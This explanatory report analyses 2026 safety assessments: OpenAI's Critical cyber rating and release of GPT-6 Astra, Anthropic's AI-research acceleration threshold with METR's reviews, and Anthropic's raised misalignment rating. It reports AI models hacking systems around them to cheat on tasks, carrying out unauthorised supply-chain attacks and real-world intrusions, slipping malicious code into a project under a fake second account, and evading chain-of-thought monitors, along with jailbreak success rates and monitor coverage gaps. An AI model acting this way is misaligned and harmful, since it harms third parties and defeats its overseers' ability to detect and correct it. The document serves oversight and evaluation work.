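The rating is easier to defend as a precaution than as a literal reading of the definition. Wrongly rating Astra below Critical could have led OpenAI to release a model able to break into very widely used software without adequate protection, whereas wrongly rating it Critical would have meant losing some weeks and some computing power. OpenAI's commercial interest mostly favoured the lower rating, which makes the decision more credible, though rating a model Critical also advertises its power.

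### The UK government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published stronger evidence on December 1. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The original Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

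This bears on the whole-attack condition, for which OpenAI had published little evidence. Many simulated networks contain a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but the institute did not plant one in this network. It had also put the network's design through a security review, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models had to find their own way in, which fits the words "novel strategies" and "hardened targets" fairly well. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also suggests that OpenAI drew the line between High and Critical in a sensible place.

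However, the test conditions favoured the models. The institute had disabled their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) emphasised. The missing security team may matter most, because Irregular found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but no better at evading detection. A company with alert defenders might therefore stop attacks that succeeded in the test.

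Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs on the Zero Energy network, so its true success rate there is very likely above 75 percent, but these runs don't show how many other networks it could enter. The time and money required are still worryingly low. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. In response, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

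### The decision to release

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the rating and 27 days after the provisional finding. By then, the company's Safety Advisory Group had made a recommendation, and the company's leaders had determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The safeguards had to address both people using Astra for attacks and Astra carrying out attacks that nobody had asked for.

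OpenAI relied heavily on restricting access to guard against misuse. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI asked Astra to build an exploit to demonstrate a flaw, it succeeded 2.4 percent of the time with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. Most users therefore get a model far less useful to an attacker than the one OpenAI rated Critical.

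An attacker could try to get around this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the hacking jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. An attacker who made ten attempts against Astra, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). The real figure should be lower, since the test covered only the model's own refusals and not the filters and account bans that back them up.

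OpenAI also had four outside companies look for jailbreaks, and gave them more information about what its filters were blocking than an ordinary user would have. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that helped with exploits, and it then added defences against them. It accepts that some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request probably still exist, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

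The case is weaker for attacks that Astra might start on its own. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. In the test, a model faces an extremely difficult hacking task and could cheat by attacking the systems around it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56 percent of the time without its normal safeguards and that Astra never did. In its launch announcement, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best follows its users' and developers' intentions.

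One scenario is a narrow basis for that description, particularly when the company designed it around a failure it already knew about. On September 28 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. Both findings can be true, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct and still engage in another. On September 9 OpenAI had added a note to its system card that the absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable.

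If Astra misbehaves, OpenAI relies on monitors that read its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that it saw evasion mainly under such instructions, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. The monitors also run alongside the model without approving each action in advance, so harm can occur before they step in. For some requests from outside developers, they can raise an alert but cannot automatically stop the task.

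OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, but it has not said what level of risk would be too high. Outsiders can therefore argue about whether Astra meets the definition of Critical, but they have no comparable definition for judging the decision to release it. OpenAI keeps its full Safeguards Report private because parts of it could help attackers, but it could still publish a target, such as how many hours a skilled team should need to find a serious jailbreak, and report whether Astra met it.

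The main argument for release is that defenders need such models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. This supports giving access to vetted defenders, though OpenAI did that more slowly than it released the restricted version to the public. The argument is weaker for the public release, because OpenAI designed that version to refuse much of the work defenders would want from it.

Withholding Astra from the public would also have left part of the danger in place. The Hugging Face incident happened inside OpenAI, during a test with deliberately reduced safeguards, and the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. OpenAI was already using Astra internally before the release, and it restarted its largest training run for later versions four days before it announced the Critical rating.

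## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, February to November 2026

Anthropic judged three times in 2026 whether AI was close to taking over AI research or dramatically speeding it up. In February the company called the risk of a catastrophe from this "very low". In August it found that it was still slightly below its capability threshold. In November it determined that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. It revised the threshold's definition twice during that time.

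Anthropic cares about this threshold partly because a company whose models speed up AI research could pass all its other thresholds in quick succession, with little time to prepare safeguards for any of them.

### How Anthropic defined the threshold

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 had a single threshold for automated research and development (R&D) in key fields, including AI. Anthropic changed its test for this threshold on April 2 and again on July 8. It called the April changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that some were substantive.

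Under the July wording, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI's overall abilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is either the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, or the rate it would expect without such help, whichever is higher.
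- It must be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, and not from other causes such as more staff or more computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic wanted the July revision to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. A large contribution from AI is therefore not enough to meet the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace as good ideas became harder to find, but AI tools kept it at the old pace. Progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because progress might just continue at the same speed.

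### What doubling the pace means

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as making two normal years' progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Because this growth compounds, effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81 times over two normal years. A company moving at double the rate would therefore increase its effective compute 81 times in one year, rather than the 18 times that doubling 9 would suggest.

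Automated research would mainly improve the algorithms. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient within the year. That is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3), so on these figures, doubling the overall pace through automation alone means tripling the pace of algorithmic research.

### February: a survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's February Risk Report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The company argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research because it could not easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It also treated AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, assuming that models would be able to automate AI research first. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

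Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so for the first step it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, which the survey defined as a chance below 50 percent. Anthropic contacted the five who answered differently and wrote that they had either been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

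In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion.

METR's most damaging criticism was that the survey's answer options were too broad. Someone who put the chance at 45 percent and someone who put it at 0.1 percent would both have had to pick "below 50 percent". Even a 5 percent chance can justify stronger safeguards, as in the calculation for Claude Opus 4, but the survey could not show whether staff put the chance above or below 5 percent. It was therefore of little use for ruling out that the threshold had been crossed.

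METR also doubted that people could answer such a question accurately. Its earlier research had found that software developers misjudge how much AI helps them. It was especially sceptical that staff who had not used a model much could estimate the most it might achieve with better tools.

Even accurate answers would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing every researcher. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people choose the overall direction. The July wording closes this gap by covering acceleration as well as replacement.

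METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields, but Anthropic had not argued for this. Anthropic could have compared its models with human experts in several sciences, or measured how much the models helped people in each.

METR had three lesser complaints about the survey. Staff could see from its title and opening that the company would use it to help rule the next safety level in or out, and it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low estimates. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could correct mistakes in only one direction, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Finally, the sample was small. Even if 15 randomly chosen employees all agree, up to 18 percent of the whole staff could disagree with them, since a sample of 15 would miss a group that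 large about 5 percent of the time (0.82^15).

METR wrote two versions of its review. The original made a significant objection to how Anthropic had counted the answers, because one of the five people it contacted had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 people below 50 percent and one missing answer. The original also noted that Anthropic had slightly overstated the result by leaving the word "modest" out of its description of the improvements to tools. METR dropped both points from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It kept the other objections and recommended that readers use the original.

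METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model doing so in any important field. Much of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic released the model. Public use also cannot provide evidence about unreleased models, and Anthropic's unreleased models became important later in the year.

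### Why staff speed is not research speed

METR's doubts about self-reports came from a randomised trial it published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they thought it had reduced their time by 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer with AI.

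The slowdown is out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on AI's effect on developers' speed, and METR thought AI was probably making them faster by then. It could not measure the gain reliably because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. But the original trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

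By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Anthropic also reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality.

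Even if every researcher really does work much faster, the research as a whole speeds up by less. Suppose a project takes ten days, six of them for writing code and analyzing results and four for waiting while a model trains. If AI makes the first part four times faster, the six days become one and a half. The project now takes five and a half days, so it goes about 1.8 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by this factor:

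1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 4 times faster | 12 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5 |

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If AI speeds up only half of the work, the whole can never go more than twice as fast. If it speeds up 80 percent of the work by the same factor of four, the whole goes 2.5 times as fast. To predict research speed, a company therefore needs to know both what share of the work AI affects and how much faster its staff feel.

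The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same work, but they choose different work when it takes less time. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Some of those extra experiments will produce nothing useful, so a person can do 12 times as much work without learning nearly 12 times as much.

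Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic assessment, made a different calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra noted that algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra used a standard economic model and assumed that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so output grows with the square root of each. If the supply of computing does not change, labour has to speed up by the square of the desired gain, or four to nine times. Since good ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, Cotra settled on roughly ten times.

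That is close to the factor of 12 that staff reported, but the match is weak support for either number because the poll was informal and Cotra called the estimate very uncertain. The two calculations also differ on whether the gains have a limit. In the first, waiting for experiments eventually stops further gains, so progress might stay near double speed for some time. In Cotra's, faster researchers always help somewhat, for instance by choosing better experiments, so progress could keep accelerating.

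### August: just under two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its estimate of the risk from models acting against their developers but kept its rating for automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than in the earlier one because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

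Anthropic relied more this time on leading indicators, measurements that change before finished models show the effect. METR had recommended some in May, such as how quickly algorithms were becoming more efficient. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems.

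Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

On November 5, METR published its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which METR described as an early warning. Figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

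METR and Anthropic disagreed less than these conclusions suggest. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. Both groups also thought that factors other than AI had caused much of the speed-up in 2025, and that AI had become more important since. They differed mainly over how to report a number so close to the threshold. METR's view was much closer to the private report than to the public one.

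The difference matters because Anthropic's policy does not state how sure the company has to be. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to rule the threshold out, which it could hardly have done while writing that a crossing was plausible. Under the 2026 policy, the threshold is met only "if we determine" that one of the two cases applies, so inconclusive evidence now leaves the company below it. This makes it much more important for outsiders to see how close the evidence came to meeting the threshold.

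### What METR could see and publish

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between its two reviews, METR (2026) also made a preliminary check of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities before the model's release in September. Anthropic gave METR different access each time and had different powers over what METR published.

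| | Review of the February report | Check of Mythos 5.1 | Autumn reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | A private supplement, the survey's questions, summaries of the follow-ups and some results of internal monitoring | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | The private August report, scores of unreleased models, training data such as computing use, forecasts and interviews with researchers |
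| Anthropic's power over the text | It could redact sensitive information or veto publication, and did neither | It could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR had objected to the general veto in spring and wanted Anthropic to have only a right to redact. The autumn terms were closer to what METR wanted. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR worked from records and interviews between August 12 and October 29, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

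Greater access did not make the evidence easier for the public to check. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing a method for accelerating AI research could spread the danger the threshold is meant to catch. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment, as METR acknowledged. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

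METR's reviews also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The policy requires a full external review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the research threshold. Anthropic found in August that it had not met the threshold, so a review was not compulsory. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one anyway but had not done so. External review is therefore optional just below the threshold, where it would be most useful because a company's own judgment matters most there.

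### How strong the evidence of doubling was

Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covered only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but did not mention the limit to well-specified tasks.

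The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index alone therefore cannot show whether the pace of progress had doubled.

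The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traced it from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, and then to 1.9 once METR added recent internal models. Someone who studied only commercially available models would see less acceleration, and see it later.

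The cause of the faster pace is harder to establish than the pace itself. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. By October, its subjective estimate was that AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have reached only 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

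After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) proposed another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread of short posts. The post argued that Anthropic may simply have caught up with a method OpenAI already used. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Few people attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because the AI agents of 2024 were too weak to do much research.

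If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's baseline was unusually slow, and the doubling reflects a late start more than automated research. METR also noted that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger. METR found a lasting change more plausible than a single jump because of newer unreleased models, but this does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, which also predicts a lasting change. METR may have had better evidence against that explanation in material that Anthropic redacted.

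If reasoning training caused the change, progress should continue at roughly its new, steady rate, but if AI is automating research, each better model should speed up work on the next one and the pace should keep rising. Whether the trend meets Anthropic's third condition, that it seem likely to produce even greater acceleration, depends on which explanation is right. It may take several more models to tell from index scores.

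Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This conclusion is reasonable because the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. It would be harder to defend if Anthropic had to be confident that progress had doubled and that AI was the reason.

### November: meeting the threshold on a forecast

Anthropic announced its change of view in a prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling them shares. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred and warned that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".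 It said it had not based this determination on observations of current models, and it removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The day before, Anthropic had reached a different conclusion about a single model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote in the model's system card, dated November 9, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

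Both findings can be true because the system card is about one model, whereas the prospectus is about how fast Anthropic expects its models to improve. Suppose a company's models normally gain 10 points a year on some index. Its latest release brings the pace to 18 points a year, and it expects its next models to raise that to 21. Its released models have not doubled the normal pace, and no model can replace its researchers. But the company expects a doubling, so under a policy that counts what it will "observe or expect", it can meet the threshold if the other two conditions hold.

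Acting on a forecast makes sense for this threshold. By the time a finished model's scores show faster progress, researchers have already used earlier models to build it and may be well into work on the next one. Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which change only after the event. If it had waited for proof, it would have added safeguards too late. Google uses alert thresholds to try to avoid the same problem.

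But Anthropic's explanation leaves the timing unclear. The July definition already included the word "expect", and in August the company privately estimated the acceleration at just under twofold. If better models were going to speed up research further, Anthropic could arguably have already expected a doubling. It may not have expected one because it believed the August estimate was too high, and it may have changed its mind after seeing its newer internal models. Outsiders cannot tell, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of the redactions.

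Nobody can later check how accurate such a forecast was, and the same is true of OpenAI's December 2025 warning about hacking. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the range of index scores it expects from its next model and the range it would have expected at the old pace. If it considers those numbers too sensitive, it could give them to METR first and release them once the model is public.

Anthropic's share offering may also have affected the announcement. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, describes an offering of 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. A company can be liable to investors if it leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose that it was near or past the threshold. Faster progress might also attract some investors.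 These incentives do not make the finding wrong, but they differ from the ones Anthropic faced when it wrote its August report.

### What changes once Anthropic meets the threshold

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. At this level, it plans ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It also plans an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic wants its own staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes.

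Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that neither a state nor a malicious insider, including its own chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic commits to delaying its own work to meet such standards only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models have contained the risk.

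Those commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those it concludes have crossed the research threshold. Anthropic has said that Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, and it has not publicly identified another model that does. It is therefore unclear whether the determination, which rests on future models, requires an external review of Anthropic's next redacted Risk Report. The commitment to delay that concerns a clear lead is slightly broader, because it also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop". Anthropic wrote on November 10 that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

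Anthropic may have reached the threshold before its safety work was ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and other accounts of the February rewrite describe a separate roadmap of safety goals. According to one of these accounts, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic thought automated research could arrive as soon as early 2027 and set goals to be ready by then. It declared the threshold met in November 2026, at least several weeks earlier than it had planned for.

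## Anthropic's August 2026 move from "very low" to "low" risk

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic rates in words the risk that remains after safeguards. In the August 2026 report, it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic calls a model misaligned when its processing includes something that could affect its output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The company also concluded that it had rated one of the weapons risks too low in February.

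| Risk of a catastrophe from | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | Very low | Low |
| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Very low, later corrected to low | Low |
| Help with novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The report also covered an internal model called Model 2, which the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

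### A rating built from claims

For misalignment, Anthropic lists eight pathways to a catastrophe. In one, a model sabotages safety research, and in another it copies itself out of the company's control. Anthropic then divides the risk into three kinds, depending on whether the misalignment is already known and how widely it shows up. The risk from each kind is the product of three factors:

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

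Anthropic does not put numbers on these factors. Mowshowitz, who went through the report claim by claim, quotes these ratings:

| Kind of misalignment | Existence or expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in certain situations | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

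Three more claims support the table: models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to get around oversight unnoticed), the eight pathways cover the dangers that matter, and the risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Within each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies factors like these, so several moderately small ones can produce a very small risk. It then adds the risks from each kind, so the total can't be smaller than the largest of them. Mowshowitz noticed that because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberate misalignment "low", the total has to be at least "low", however safe everything else is.

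### Claims that fail together

Suppose a dangerous kind of misalignment has a 5 percent chance of existing. If it exists, it has a 10 percent chance of leading a model to attempt something catastrophic, and the attempt has a 20 percent chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance of all three happening is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

This is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Monitors might miss 20 percent of ordinary misbehaviour, but they would probably miss far more from a model that had already hidden its misalignment throughout testing. To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that models can hide what they are doing, and that the three figures above are averages over both cases:

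| | Average | Models cannot hide (90% likely) | Models can hide (10% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment exists | 5% | 2% | 32% |
| It leads to a catastrophic attempt | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| Nobody stops the attempt | 20% | 12% | 92% |
| All three | 0.1% if independent | 0.012% | 16.2% |

The true risk is 0.9 × 0.012% + 0.1 × 16.2%, or about 1.6 percent. That is 16 times the first answer, although none of the averages has changed. Nearly all the risk now comes from the case in which models can hide, so better evidence for the other claims would hardly reduce it. Halving the 10 percent chance of that case would roughly halve the risk.

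Anthropic wrote that many of its other claims would fail if its models did have strong covert capabilities, and that it was concerned it might be wrong about whether they do. Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to the claim that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from widespread unknown misalignment. If such misalignment exists, the company has already failed to detect it, so it has probably not guarded against it either.

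### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic raised the rating because of incidents in tests of hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. The tests were meant to run without the models' hacking safeguards, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment also gave the models internet access. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

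The institute had run one challenge 122 times, using several models. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, ten runs led to actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, the model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to make it look as if someone else approved of the change.

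Anthropic's benchmarks had given less warning of this. Its tests of covert capabilities measure whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. A model can do badly on these tests and still attack a stranger's computer to complete its assigned task. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's analysis focuses on models that intend harm, although in most recent incidents at AI companies the harm was a by-product of something else.

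The arguments for a low rating stayed much the same. Anthropic wrote that these arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts of the institute's test.

That response was reasonable because an unexpected failure is evidence against the whole argument, even if it doesn't refute any single claim. In the example above, increasing the chance of the shared failure from 10 to 15 percent raises the overall risk from 1.6 to 2.4 percent.

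The incidents also gave a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour, even if a model made no effort to hide it. Anthropic found its three cases only by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. According to the commentary, Anthropic's automated monitors checked only 0.2 percent of the category of traffic in which the incidents occurred. At that rate, an attack with 100 separately sampled steps has about an 18 percent chance of having at least one step checked (1 − 0.998^100). In a later letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office listed among its unanswered questions whether the company could confirm that there had been no other incidents.

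### The correction to the February weapons rating

In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, safeguards against biological weapons had not been running on some traffic from outside contractors whose feedback it uses to improve its models. About 50,000 people exchanged roughly 133 million messages and answers with models during that time. Only the contracting firms had vetted these people. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the report, although most of the press led with the misalignment rating.

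The gap had existed since Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, so they had never worked for this group. The setting that turned them off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, which made the failure harder to spot. When Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low" in February 2026, the gap had existed for about nine months. In August the company changed that February rating to "low".

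Anthropic used another model to search the transcripts it still had for suspicious ones. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the search flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. This suggests that the gap did little harm, but it does not show that the risk was very low while the gap was open. Anthropic also argues that someone would need weeks of repeated help to get much closer to a weapon. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that an attacker stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

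A small gap matters most when the safeguards are otherwise good. Suppose that 1 percent of would-be attackers can get through an unguarded route. If the safeguards stop 95 percent of the others, the gap increases the number who succeed by about a fifth. If they stop 99.9 percent, the gap increases the number elevenfold. A company can therefore badly underestimate the remaining risk if it tests how well its safeguards resist attack but doesn't check that they are switched on everywhere. Anthropic's main worry was that there might be other mistakes like this one.

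### Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons

On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and judged, "with some uncertainty", that it was below the capability threshold for novel weapons, meaning that it could not replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need. As a precaution, Anthropic already treated the model as having crossed the lower threshold, which covers known weapons.

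The automated tests gave the most reason for concern. Anthropic used two, both based on unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics. In the first, the model had to predict from a small set of measurements which RNA sequences would score well on an unnamed property, then design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people with strong backgrounds in biology and machine learning. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's first threshold, the 75th percentile of their scores, and also beat the 90th percentile on prediction. In the second test, the model had to predict which variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. It beat the threshold, which was the score of a standard public tool.

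OpenAI tests a similar skill, but GPT-6 Astra didn't reach OpenAI's pass mark. The companies use different measures and pass marks, so this doesn't show that Astra is worse at the task. Anthropic regards success on its two tests as necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold, so the decision ultimately depended on experts' judgment of the model.

Specialists rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Two chemists found the new model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

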